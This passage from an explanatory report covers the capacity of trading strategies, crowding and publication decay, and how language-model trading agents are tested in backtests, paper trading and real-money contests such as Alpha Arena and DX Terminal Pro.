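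Together the nine earn $1,185, almost exactly the maximum possible profit from this opportunity. They reach it only because each trader's $100,000 order happened to be about a ninth of the most profitable total. Each trader could earn more by ordering more, since the other eight would pay most of the resulting price increase.

If n traders each choose the most profitable size for themselves, taking the others' orders as given, the total comes to

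V(a/Yσ)² × (2n/(2n + 1))².

A single trader orders 4/9 of the break-even size, as found above, while nine traders together order about 90 percent of it. Each of the nine orders about $200,000 and earns $42, for a total order of $1.8 million and a combined profit of $378. As more traders join, the total order approaches the break-even size and the combined profit shrinks toward zero, even though every trader has sized their orders sensibly.

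This example covers one stock on one day. Real strategies spread their money over hundreds of stocks and trade repeatedly. Impact also fades after an order ends, so copies that trade at different times harm one another less. Capacity estimates for real strategies must account for all this, and they have differed by a factor of ten.

### How much money real strategies can take

Much of the argument concerns momentum, the strategy of buying stocks that have recently risen. Its returns are high on paper, but it requires frequent trading because the list of recent winners changes quickly. Robert Korajczyk and Ronnie Sadka estimated in 2004 that a momentum fund would only break even once it reached $2 billion to $5 billion, which is small for a large investment firm.

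Korajczyk and Sadka tested momentum as earlier researchers had defined it, without trying to reduce trading costs. In *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2015) studied how much investors could gain by reducing those costs, and found that the most effective simple method is to set a stricter rule for buying a stock than for keeping it. An ordinary strategy might hold the top 10 percent of stocks, sell any that fall just below that cutoff, and buy them back a month later. A cost-aware version buys from the top 10 percent but keeps a stock until it leaves the top 20 percent.

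Trading costs were still large. Buying and later selling a stock typically cost more than 0.5 percent in total. A strategy that replaced a fifth of its holdings each month lost at least 0.2 percentage points of monthly return to these costs. Most of the strategies that replaced less than half of their holdings each month remained profitable after costs, but few of the faster ones did.

Those figures cover spreads but not market impact. To estimate capacity, Novy-Marx and Velikov added impact and calculated how much new money could follow each strategy before the last trader to act no longer made a profit. For momentum, they estimated a little over $5 billion of shares bought and the same amount sold short. Their estimate included cost-saving rules but was still about the same as Korajczyk and Sadka's.

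*Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2012) reached a very different result using a large investment manager's records of nearly $1 trillion of real trades in 19 countries between 1998 and 2011. The manager's trading costs were less than a tenth of earlier estimates, and the paper estimated a break-even size of $52 billion for momentum in the United States. A later version, *Trading Costs* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2018), extended the data to $1.7 trillion of trades in 21 countries over 19 years and again found costs about a tenth of earlier estimates.

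The estimates for US stocks, in billions of dollars, were:

| Strategy | Novy-Marx and Velikov | Frazzini and colleagues (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies | 20 to 169 | 103 |
| Value | 21 to 51 | 83 |
| Momentum | 5 to 6 | 52 |

The ranges come from two ways of building each portfolio, one with far fewer stocks than the other. For small companies and value, the two teams' results are fairly close when the portfolio is broad. They disagree mainly about momentum, where costs matter most.

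The shape of the cost curve may explain part of the gap. In Novy-Marx and Velikov's results, each extra billion dollars lowers a strategy's risk-adjusted return by the same amount. Under the square-root law, the decline is steep at first and then flattens. A straight line based on the impact of ordinary small trades would tend to overstate the cost of very large ones, and so understate capacity.

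Frazzini and colleagues give two other reasons. Earlier studies used public data, which reflect the costs of the average trader, including people who are in a hurry or trading on news. Those studies also estimated costs for portfolios that had been designed without considering trading costs.

### How patience lowers costs

The manager in these studies decides what to own separately from how to trade. Slow-moving models, based on characteristics such as value and momentum, produce a list of desired positions. A computer program then trades towards those positions as cheaply as it can, but does not choose which stocks to buy or sell. Orders take less than a day to complete on average, and no more than three days.

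A trader who has a day to complete an order can use limit orders, which avoid paying the spread when they fill, and can trade more when many shares are on offer and less when there are few. Bonart describes this as the normal practice of modern brokers. It is consistent with the finding that impact doesn't depend on speed, because the saving comes from avoiding the spread and choosing good moments. A slow order that did neither would save little.

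Some limit orders never fill. The manager's records include the trades it intended and the prices at the time, so Frazzini and colleagues could count the unfilled orders when they measured implementation shortfall.

A patient investor can also be flexible about which stocks to own. If one stock with strong momentum is expensive to trade, another may do nearly as well. Frazzini and colleagues calculated portfolios that kept trading costs down while limiting tracking error, the usual measure of how far a portfolio's returns stray from the original strategy's, to one percentage point. Worldwide, this raised the break-even size for momentum from $89 billion to $122 billion, and for value from $190 billion to $811 billion. Momentum gained less because its signal fades, which limits how long an investor can put off a trade.

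Frazzini and colleagues checked whether the manager's costs were low because it avoided stocks that were expensive to trade. They looked at the first trades it made for new clients who required it to follow a set index. The manager had little freedom over what to buy for these clients, and its costs were the same. This is good evidence that its choice of stocks doesn't explain the low costs. It is weaker evidence about larger orders, because the manager presumably kept its orders to amounts it could trade cheaply. The $52 billion figure comes from applying a cost model to a hypothetical fund, and nobody has tested it by running a momentum fund of that size.

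Novy-Marx and Velikov also object that the data are private, cover a fairly short period and are limited to larger stocks. The study's three authors also have an interest in the answer. All three list affiliations with AQR Capital Management, which invests in many of these strategies and is presumably the manager in question, though they describe it only as a large institutional one. A firm that sells momentum funds benefits if people believe that such funds can grow. Novy-Marx had a similar tie, since he was consulting for the investment firm Dimensional Fund Advisors at the time of his and Velikov's 2014 draft.

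Both sets of figures can be roughly right for different traders. A skilled manager may well trade at a tenth of the average cost, while the typical fund in Patton and Weller's study kept almost none of the momentum return. If so, momentum has no single capacity, and an estimate is useful only with a description of who is trading and how. A capacity estimate for an AI agent would have the same limit if its developer had tested only its stock picks and not how well it carries out trades.

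### What happens after others learn of a strategy

All these capacity estimates assume the strategy will keep earning its past return before trading costs, and calculate how much those costs would reduce it. But other investors may find the same strategy, and their orders move prices before the original investor trades, which lowers the return even before costs are subtracted.

Researchers can measure this effect using strategies published in academic journals, because each strategy became public on a known date. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that 80 published studies had found to predict stock returns. For each characteristic, they formed a portfolio that bought the 20% of stocks with the best predicted returns and sold short the 20% with the worst. They compared the portfolios' returns across three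 periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

The average portfolio earned 0.58 percent a month in the original period, 0.40 percent between the end of the data and publication, and 0.26 percent after publication. These averages mix different portfolios and different years, so McLean and Pontiff also compared each portfolio with its own earlier record. By that measure, returns were 26 percent lower in the gap before publication and 58 percent lower after it.

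McLean and Pontiff use the gap between the two figures to separate the effect of bad statistics from that of informed trading. If a characteristic worked only by chance, its returns should fall as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone reads the article. They treat the 26 percent decline as an upper limit on how much chance had inflated the results, because some of it may also come from investors who heard of a finding before publication and started trading on it. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the strategy from the published research.

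Other market changes after publication fit this explanation. Trading volume rose in the stocks the strategies used, and short sellers shifted towards the stocks the research identified as bad. Returns also fell less where the stocks were expensive or risky to trade, which would have made the strategies harder for other investors to copy. If the returns had simply been a reward for bearing risk, publication should not have changed them, since investors would still have wanted payment for the risk.

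In the earlier example, a 58 percent decline would reduce the edge from 0.4 percent to about 0.17 percent. Because the break-even size depends on the square of the edge, it would fall from $2 million to about $350,000. An investor who kept trading $889,000, previously the most profitable size, would lose money.

McLean and Pontiff's returns don't include trading costs, so investors would actually earn less. Novy-Marx and Velikov estimate that a strategy that replaces a fifth of its holdings each month would lose at least 0.2 percentage points of the remaining 0.26 percent to these costs. Many of the published portfolios also give tiny companies the same weight as large ones, which makes trading two to three times as expensive and could turn the remaining return negative.

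### Is copying really the cause?

The main rival explanation is that all such strategies, whether published or not, became less profitable over time. Trading became cheaper and hedge funds grew, especially after the early 1990s. Because the articles came out over the same decades, a general decline could look like an effect of publication. McLean and Pontiff tested for this by comparing each portfolio with the others in the same month. The decline after publication was still 53 percent, so a trend that affected every strategy equally cannot explain it.

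Chance may account for more of the fall than the 26 points McLean and Pontiff allow for it. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* looks for features of a strategy that predict how much its performance will fall. Newer strategies lose more, and the year of publication alone explains 30 percent of the variation. Either copying or careless searching could produce this pattern, but the other important predictors point to careless searching. One is the number of calculations needed to produce the signal. A researcher who allows more calculations has more ways to find a pattern by accident.

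Unpublished strategies also fade, which is harder to explain by copying. When researchers use a computer to search 29,000 accounting ratios and keep those that predicted returns in the past, about half of the return remains in later years. Published strategies keep about the same share. If publication were the main cause of the decline, published strategies should have lost more. Copying could still be a cause, because investment firms run the same kind of search and may have traded on these ratios without any article to guide them. But the comparison weakens the idea that a strategy first becomes known when a journal publishes it.

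The timing of the decline does not clearly show its cause. If chance were the whole explanation, returns should have dropped as soon as the original data ended, but they held steady for twelve months before falling. After publication, returns stayed at their reduced level for two years, fell further in the third and fourth, and partly recovered in the fifth. McLean and Pontiff warn that such short periods contain too little data for firm conclusions. Their estimate also changed with the sample. An earlier version of their paper, with 82 characteristics, reported a decline of 35 percent after publication instead of 58 percent.

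The decline is well established, and investors can expect a published strategy to earn perhaps half of what its backtest shows, before costs. How much of the decline comes from other investors copying the strategy is uncertain. Evidence from trading volume and short selling strongly suggests that some of it does, but the estimate of 32 points depends on separating the effects of chance and copying more precisely than the data allow.

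### August 2007: when everyone sells at once

Crowding means that many investors hold the same positions because they follow similar strategies. It normally lowers their profits, as in the example of the nine copies, but it is more dangerous when some of them need to exit those positions.

In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that chose stocks by computer had some of their worst losses ever, although the overall stock market moved little. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy like those the funds used, buying stocks that had recently done poorly and selling those that had done well. The simulated portfolio lost just under 7 percent from 7 to 9 August and made back most of it on 10 August.

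Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large funds had sold their holdings in a hurry, probably to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments elsewhere. Such a fund owns one group of stocks and has sold another group short. To close its positions, it must sell the first group, which lowers their prices, and buy back the second, which raises their prices. Other funds with similar positions then lose money on both groups. The overall market hardly moves because the selling and buying roughly cancel out.

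Borrowing made the losses dangerous. Suppose a fund owns $4 of stocks and is short another $4 for every dollar of its investors' money. If another fund sells $1 million of each stock they both own and buys back $1 million of each stock they are both short, then under the square-root law and the earlier numbers, each price moves about 0.28 percent against the first fund. Across $8 of positions, this costs it 2.3 percent of its investors' money. If the loss forces it and two others to make the same trades, the price movement doubles to 0.57 percent and the total loss to 4.5 percent, which may force still more funds to sell. Prices recover when the selling stops, but a fund that has already closed its positions doesn't benefit.

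Funds keep their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo inferred this sequence from prices and called it a hypothesis. The quick recovery supports their hypothesis, because there would have been no reason for prices to return within days if bad news about the companies had caused the losses.

A fund could not have detected this danger by backtesting on data from before August 2007, because it came from how many others had adopted similar strategies and how much they had borrowed. Neither appears in a history of stock prices, though prices contain indirect signs of crowding. McLean and Pontiff found that once a strategy was published, its returns moved more closely with those of other published strategies and less closely with those of strategies not yet published, as one would expect if the same investors had begun to trade all the published ones.

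## Language models as traders: simulated orders and real money

Developers have begun to let language models choose investments, and they mostly test these agents with backtests. Every backtest needs a rule for when an order fills and at what price. In *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, Xue (2026) measured how much a ranking of agents depends on that rule. Xue tested twelve trading policies on identical prices under six sets of execution rules. Five took their signals from language models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the other seven used simpler methods, including buy-and-hold, momentum and random allocation.

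### How fill rules change a ranking

TradeArena, a testbed described in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), can delay a trading order, fill only part of it or reject it. Xue used it to test language models on computer-generated prices, which no model could have seen in training. Each run began with $100,000 and lasted 12 decisions. At each decision, a model gave every asset a score from −1 to 1, and a shared program turned the scores into orders. Xue repeated the run on ten price paths in each of three kinds of market: calm, highly volatile, and prone to sudden jumps.

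An order filled at

fill price = closing price × (1 ± [spread/2 + s₀ + κ(q/V) + λv]),

with a plus sign for purchases and a minus sign for sales. Here s₀ is a fixed cost of 0.02 percent, q is the number of shares filled, and V is the number that the whole market traded in that period. The gap between the period's highest and lowest prices, as a share of the closing price, is v. The constants κ and λ set how much an order pays for its size and for volatility.

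In the near-ideal setting, every order fills immediately and in full, and the only costs are s₀ and a commission of 0.01 percent. In the default setting, an order waits one period and cannot exceed 5 percent of the volume, with κ set to 0.15 and λ to 0.1. Each of the other four settings changes the default by adding a spread, lengthening the delay, lowering the volume limit, or worsening all the conditions at once.

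Suppose an agent in the default setting buys 350 shares, about the largest position a $100,000 account could hold. The stock closes at $100 after moving within a $2 range, and the market has traded a million shares. The agent pays about $100.23 per share. Of the extra 23 cents, 20 come from volatility and only half a cent from the order's size.

Xue ranked the policies by their Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return relative to risk. It is the average return, usually after subtracting the return on safe government debt, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Xue left out the subtraction and scaled the result to a year:

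Sharpe ratio = √252 × average return per period / standard deviation.

Xue compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Between the near-ideal and default settings, τ was 0.82 in calm markets and 0.21 in volatile ones. Twelve policies make 66 pairs, so 6 pairs changed order in calm markets and 26 in volatile ones.

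Under near-ideal rules in volatile markets, simple methods took the top five places, with random allocation fifth, ahead of every language model. Under the default rules, each language model rose two to seven places, and language models took four of the top five. A tester who tried only one of these settings could have reported its ranking as a finding about how well language models trade.

Neither ranking is reliable, though. The 95 percent confidence interval for τ runs from 0.00 to 0.52 in volatile markets and from 0.48 to 0.94 in calm ones, so the intervals overlap slightly. Many of the policies had nearly equal scores, and a standard deviation estimated from 12 returns can change a lot when a delay shifts a single trade. When Xue ranked by total return instead, agreement in volatile markets rose to 0.70.

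The number of assets also seems to matter. With 11 of the policies, agreement in volatile markets rose from 0.24 with two assets to 0.71 with three or five and 0.85 with ten, although the intervals overlap here too. The figure of 0.21 therefore applies to a short contest between policies of similar strength with two assets to trade. Some public contests between AI traders are almost as short.

*AEL* (2026) tested an agent that adjusts its portfolio by reflecting on earlier results, leaving trading costs out of the run and subtracting them afterwards. Costs of up to 0.2 percent lowered the agent's Sharpe ratio by about 0.8, but it stayed in first place at every cost level, so a large lead can evidently survive ordinary costs. But this method doesn't show how costs might have changed the agent's trades. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), which tests strategies for markets where people bet on events, found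 that changing fees, capital or liquidity can alter later trades.

In Xue's experiment, a policy's own fill rate and trading costs explained less than 2 percent of the variation in how far its rank moved. For nine policies in volatile markets, Xue also took the decisions made under near-ideal rules and replayed them under the default rules. Agreement between the rankings was 0.56, compared with 0.44 when the models made new decisions. The execution rules therefore change the ranking even when the decisions stay the same. Agreement may be lower with new decisions because a model that holds a different portfolio chooses differently, or only because language models vary their answers.

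Xue also repeated the experiment with $30 million per account, but only for the seven simple policies. The volume limit restricted between 33 and 95 percent of fills, and the size-related cost of an order at the 5 percent limit was 0.75 percent. Agreement in volatile markets was 0.81 at both account sizes. For these policies, trading frequency affected the ranking more than whether they reached the limit. Profits can still change when the ranking is stable, because the formula makes all large orders cost more.

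Even the $30 million test has a static environment. An order changes the price the agent pays but not the next price on the path, and no other trader notices the order, copies it or raises an offer in response. The size term is a fixed charge that stands in for market impact. Xue therefore measured the effect of frictions, and other traders' reactions would have an additional effect.

### Costs in published studies

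Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, checked how 18 studies of trading with language models reported their methods. They counted costs as fully reported if a study gave figures for commission and at least one other cost, such as the spread, in all its relevant experiments. None of the 14 studies to which this standard applied met it; seven gave some cost information and seven gave none. Xu and colleagues chose the studies by hand, so these counts don't show how common the problem is. A study that omits costs may also still be right about its agent.

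One of the seven that gave no information is the study of TradingAgents, a well-known system in which several language models divide the work of analyst, trader and risk manager. Ye and colleagues later tested it on five stocks over one year. According to Xu and colleagues, costs roughly halved its Sharpe ratio in that test, from 0.43 to 0.22, but they could not reconstruct the portfolio's ratio or all the costs from the published results.

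Neither figure shows that the system can make money. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, calculated confidence intervals for the Sharpe ratios of 26 similar runs, each lasting about a year. The typical 95 percent interval was 3.9 units wide, so an agent with no skill could easily get 0.43 or 0.22 by luck. The drop between them is better evidence than either number because both come from the same run.

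The longest continuous test lasted less than a year in eight of the ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates. Some developers also chose the best version after seeing the results. FinMem's developers, for example, picked the risk setting that had earned the most during the test, which inflates the score just as reporting the best of twenty versions would.

### Preset market manipulation

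Real traders sometimes try to mislead one another. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TraderBench*, imitated this by altering historical cryptocurrency prices. Each agent traded four versions of the data:

- the original prices
- prices with random noise and bursts of trading volume
- prices with changed trends and false breakouts, in which a price seems to leave its usual range
- prices with false signals designed to trigger popular trading rules.

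A score from 0 to 100 combined the agent's return, Sharpe ratio, share of winning trades and largest loss.

Seven of the 12 models scored about 32 to 34 on every version. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models hardly traded, or bought once and held, which would protect them from false signals but also make them miss most opportunities. The other five traded more actively. Four scored slightly or clearly higher with the false signals than with the original prices. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 43.1 to 49.1. The fifth, Gemma3-27B, fell from 62.7 to 55.2 with the false signals, but it fell much further, to 34.2, with random noise. Yuan and colleagues ran each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

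These results are weak evidence of how the models would do against a real manipulator. Yuan and colleagues chose the false signals in advance and used the same kinds for every agent, so TraderBench's environment is still static. An adaptive adversary would watch which signals a particular agent trades on, fake those, and take the other side of its orders. Gemma3-27B's sensitivity to noise suggests a weakness that such an adversary might exploit, but measuring how much it could be exploited would require an opponent that searches for the most damaging price movements.

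### Beating the market on Chinese shares

Some language models have beaten the market in careful simulations. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a simulated million yuan each to invest in the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. The test ran from January 2024 to April 2026. Orders filled at the next day's opening price, with fees of 0.05 percent to buy and 0.15 percent to sell. Five models beat the index, and the best returned more than twice as much as the index.

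| Model | Total return (%) | Turnover | Contribution of stock selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 32 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 14 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | 14 | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 32 | 0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3 | 44 | −7.4 |
| CSI300 index | 36.9 | 0 | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9 | 25 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 101 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4 | 73 | −43.0 |
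| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | 100 | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2 | 85 | −77.8 |

Turnover is how many times a year an agent replaced its portfolio. The four models with the worst returns also traded the most. At these fees, selling everything and buying something else costs 0.2 percent of the portfolio's value, so a turnover of 100 costs 20 percent a year if a sale and the purchase that replaces it count as one trade, or 10 percent if they count as two. Zhu and colleagues attribute even larger losses to the stocks these models chose.

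To find out where the returns came from, Zhu and colleagues split each stock's daily return into three parts:

r = f₀ + Σₖ xₖλₖ + ε.

Here f₀ is the return common to all the stocks that day. The middle term covers nine styles, such as momentum and volatility, where xₖ is how strongly the stock displays style k and λₖ is that style's return that day. The remaining return, ε, is specific to the stock. Adding up ε over an agent's holdings shows whether the agent picked stocks that did better than others with similar characteristics.

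Qwen3.6-Plus gained 41.8 points from the common return and 29.2 from styles, and lost 0.7 from stock selection. Only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from stock selection, and its gain of 0.2 points was practically zero. An investor could have earned similar returns by holding any portfolio with the same styles. Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 conventional machine-learning models trained on earlier prices. The best returned 86.6 percent, slightly more than Qwen3.6-Plus, and its largest fall from a peak was 7 percent, compared with 24 percent for Qwen3.6-Plus.

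The gains still have some value, since choosing a style is also an investment decision. But these styles paid off in one rising market, and a different period could reverse the result. The simulation includes fees but no market impact, so prices would have been the same if a thousand investors had run Qwen3.6-Plus. The result supports the idea that a small account could have made money after ordinary fees, but it doesn't show how much money could have been invested this way.

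### A less favourable test on US stocks

Wang's test on US stocks gave weaker results. Six models traded 56 large stocks during a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Each account started with $100,000 and could change its holdings once every five trading days. Orders filled at the next opening price, and trading costs included market impact, estimated with the square-root formula.

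In the rising market, the six models' average returns ranged from −0.6 to 8.1 percent when the stocks' names were hidden so that the models couldn't recognise them. The S&P 500 gained 12.1 percent, and a simple rule that followed price trends gained 19.0 percent. All six models lost less than the index in 2022, mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. They handled the 2020 crash badly, with an average of 69 percent of their money in stocks at the peak, 14 percent at the bottom, and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

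Wang then estimated each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. None of the 91 alphas was reliably different from zero, and their average was −2.3 percent a year. Wang also replaced the stock in every decision with a random one from the same industry. The agents' average decision ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, where an agent with no skill would rank at the 50th.

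The agents were good at following instructions. When Wang told a GPT-based agent to keep 30 percent of its money in cash in uncertain markets, it cut the share it held in stocks by an average of 30 percentage points. That could help an investor who has a sound strategy and wants a program to carry it out. The six models were small or mid-sized, so the test doesn't show whether the strongest models choose better stocks.

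### Leaks of past prices and future news

A language model's training data may cover the period used for its simulated trading. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements and gave the correct direction 75 percent of the time. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is not reliably above zero.

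Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding company names and dates. They then gave ten models the disguised data and asked them to identify the stock and the date. Even with five guesses at the stock and a margin of seven trading days for the date, the highest success rate was only 1.5 percent.

Hiding company names changed how Step-3.5-Flash reasoned. When it could see the names, it justified purchases with company facts that were not in its price data, and once cited the date of a past jump in a stock. When the names were hidden, it discussed only recent returns and volatility. Its trading returns hardly changed, at −2.1 percent with names and −1.8 percent without. For this model, memory seems to have affected the explanations more than the returns.

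News can also leak future information into a backtest. If a company publishes good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, a backtest that matches news and prices by date lets the agent buy at that day's closing price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good company news and sold short after bad news. With news and prices matched by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32 percent per trade, but all of that profit came from trades no one could have made. When the rule could trade only after publication, it lost 0.07 percent.

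Wang's language-model agents, however, did not profit from the same mistake. Getting each evening's news early changed their total return by −1.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4.4 to 1.9. Their orders still filled at the next opening price, which already reflected the news. A leak can make a worthless strategy look profitable only if the backtest also lets the agent trade at the price from before the news.

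### Live prices without real orders

A test on live prices avoids both leaks, because later prices don't exist yet when the model trades. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested 21 language models for 50 days on current prices and news. Models that ranked high on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, did not necessarily trade better. *AI-Trader* (2025) tested agents on US stocks, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and most had poor returns and managed risk weakly. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), results depended more on the software built around the language model than on the choice of model.

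A test can use live prices without placing real orders. Xu and colleagues found that LiveTradeBench calculated the value of imaginary portfolios, without fees or spreads. DeepFund, another test on current data, also left out transaction fees. No seller had to accept the agents' prices in either test, so the scores still come from simulated trading.

Paper trading can still show that an agent has no advantage to begin with. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) studied a service on which users created more than 500 trading agents. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that let people bet on a price with borrowed money. Most had imaginary accounts of $10,000, though a few users traded real money. The simulated orders always filled at the current price, so they had no slippage, the difference between the expected price and the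 price paid.

Even on these generous terms, the agents lost $217,000 between June and late July 2026, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. A perfect model of frictions and reactions would only have made the loss larger. Over four days in August, 41 percent of their trades made money, compared with 50 percent for ordinary traders on the same exchange.

Barton and colleagues found that the agents lost money partly because they did not borrow less when markets were volatile. Half of the agents' positions used borrowing of at least five times the money committed, in both the calmest and the most volatile markets. The typical trade lost 0.1 percent in the calmest sixth of cases and almost 1 percent in the most volatile sixth. How much an agent borrowed depended mainly on a risk slider that users set when they created it.

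### Alpha Arena: $10,000 accounts and real fees

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research company Nof1, used real money. Its first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies on the Hyperliquid exchange, with the same instructions and no human help. They had only numerical market data and no news. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as finding out whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance.

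News reports give different final balances. The figures below come from the profits and losses in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* and from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which cites results shared by Nof1's founder.

| Model | Benzinga | ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
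| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

Benzinga's figures are probably more accurate than ForkLog's. Benzinga reported a 62.7 percent loss for GPT-5, which matches Stocktwits' *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* and the loss of more than 62 percent in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. ForkLog's figure implies a loss of 58.7 percent. Both sets of figures show the same two winners and a combined loss for the six models of between 28 and 30 percent of their $60,000.

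Fees were a large part of the losses. Benzinga quotes Nof1 as finding that profits were "dominated by trading costs in early runs", because the models traded too often for small gains. Gemini made 238 trades and lost $5,671, while Claude made 38 and lost $3,081.

Borrowing magnified the fees because an exchange charges them on the whole position. If a trader borrows to hold a position worth 17 times the account, a fee of 0.05 percent takes 0.85 percent of the account. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* reports that on 31 October Qwen was $3,121 ahead after paying $1,565 in fees, which had taken a third of its profit before costs. A backtest that ignored fees would have shown a gain of about 47 percent instead of 31 percent, even if it had predicted every price correctly.

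The ranking could change quickly. In the same snapshot, DeepSeek led with a gain of 48 percent, but three days later it finished with a gain of less than 5 percent. Datawallet lists DeepSeek's leverage at 12.9 times. If that applied to the whole account, a price movement of a little over 2 percent against its positions could have caused the drop.

The next season, 1.5, moved to US stocks. Eight models took part from 20 November 2025, again with $10,000 per account, according to *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. Aigazine reports that the season ended on 3 December and involved $320,000 in total, which would mean 32 accounts, or four per model. The best single account, traded by Grok 4.20, reached $14,673. Grok 4.20 averaged about $11,060 across all its accounts and was the only model to finish with a profit, according to Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok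 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models*, which relied on a post on X.

The winners of the first season did badly in the second. Soon after it closed, Qwen3 Max averaged $5,953 and DeepSeek $5,940, Aigazine reported, a loss of about 40 percent for each. The reversal may have happened because the seasons used different markets, since a model could be good at trading cryptocurrencies and bad at trading stocks, but luck explains it just as easily.

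Two weeks is far too short to tell skill from luck. Wang's agents couldn't borrow and kept about half their money in cash, yet a full year of trading left a standard error of 7.2 percentage points in each estimate of alpha. Trading for only two weeks, about a twenty-fifth of a year, would make the error in an annualized estimate five times as large, or 36 points. Borrowing would increase it further.

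Small details of a test can also change the result. When Wang repeated a model's run and changed nothing but the random seed, the two final returns differed by an average of 5.2 points. Barton and colleagues gave pairs of agents identical settings but schedules offset by 15 minutes. One pair ended with −$88 and $21, another with $17 and −$38, and a third with $9 and −$75. In a contest with 32 accounts, the best one will usually look impressive even if no model has any skill.

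Alpha Arena measured trading frictions well, because the fees were real and every trade needed a counterparty willing to accept the price. Designers of a simulation can only make assumptions about these. But the contest hardly measured how the market reacts to an agent. A $10,000 account is too small to show how much money a strategy can trade before its own orders hurt its returns, and it gives other traders little reason to study the agent.

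Newer contests with real money have the same strength. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes one called Prediction Arena, in which leading models trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges for bets on future events. Foresight Arena itself scores forecast accuracy. This avoids rewarding lucky trades but does not test whether a model could have bought at the price it wanted.

### Thousands of copies in a small market

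In the largest real-money test among these cases, thousands of copies of one language model traded in the same small market. For 21 days in February and March 2026, users of DX Terminal Pro funded 3,505 accounts, called vaults, with a total of 4,984 of the cryptocurrency ether. A copy of Qwen3-235B traded each vault, choosing among 12 memecoins, tokens that usually have little value beyond their popularity. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) reports that the model version and basic instructions stayed fixed throughout, while owners could adjust their agent's settings and strategy or pause it.

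The average vault held only about 1.4 ether, but the copies often acted together. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour, peaking at 441 purchases a minute. Over the three weeks, Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes. The vaults' holdings also became more alike. For an average pair, the number of tokens both held, divided by the number either held, rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

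Such crowding almost certainly moved prices. The tokens traded on Uniswap, where buyers trade with a shared pool of tokens and a formula raises the price after each purchase. An agent that bought FEET late in that hour paid more because hundreds of copies had already bought it. The nine identical traders in the earlier example were in the same situation, but here there were more than a thousand.

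The median vault ended with about half of what its owner had put in, and 16.2 percent of vaults made a profit. But owners withdrew 92 percent of all the ether deposited. The overall share may be higher than the median because larger vaults did better or because their owners left much of the money unused.

Crowding was only one cause of these losses, and perhaps not the main one. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3 percent, so a token had to rise by about 4.8 percent before a buyer could sell it without a loss. Fees alone would halve an account that bought and sold with all its money fifteen times. The average vault made nearly 90 transactions, though many may have involved only part of its money. The organisers also removed the weakest token from time to time.

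Barton and colleagues looked at 908 vaults that had bought a token on its launch day. Of the 82 that still held it when they measured, 89 percent were at a loss, and the average return was −20 percent. These figures don't cover the 826 that had sold, some of them perhaps at a profit to later buyers, and the study did not estimate how much the agents' own buying cost them. The agents also did not always trade in the same direction, and 93 percent of trades took place within five minutes of an opposite one.

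Part of the similarity may have come from what the agents saw. In the later service with user-created agents, the screen listed the three coins that had risen most. The agents chose the third coin about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed, although the two coins were otherwise similar. If thousands of agents read the same list, many will probably buy the same coins, even if their owners have given them different strategies. A developer could vary the list and measure how much less often the agents buy the same coins, but the effect on prices would still depend on how many copies are trading.

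## Project Vend: a simulated shop and a real one

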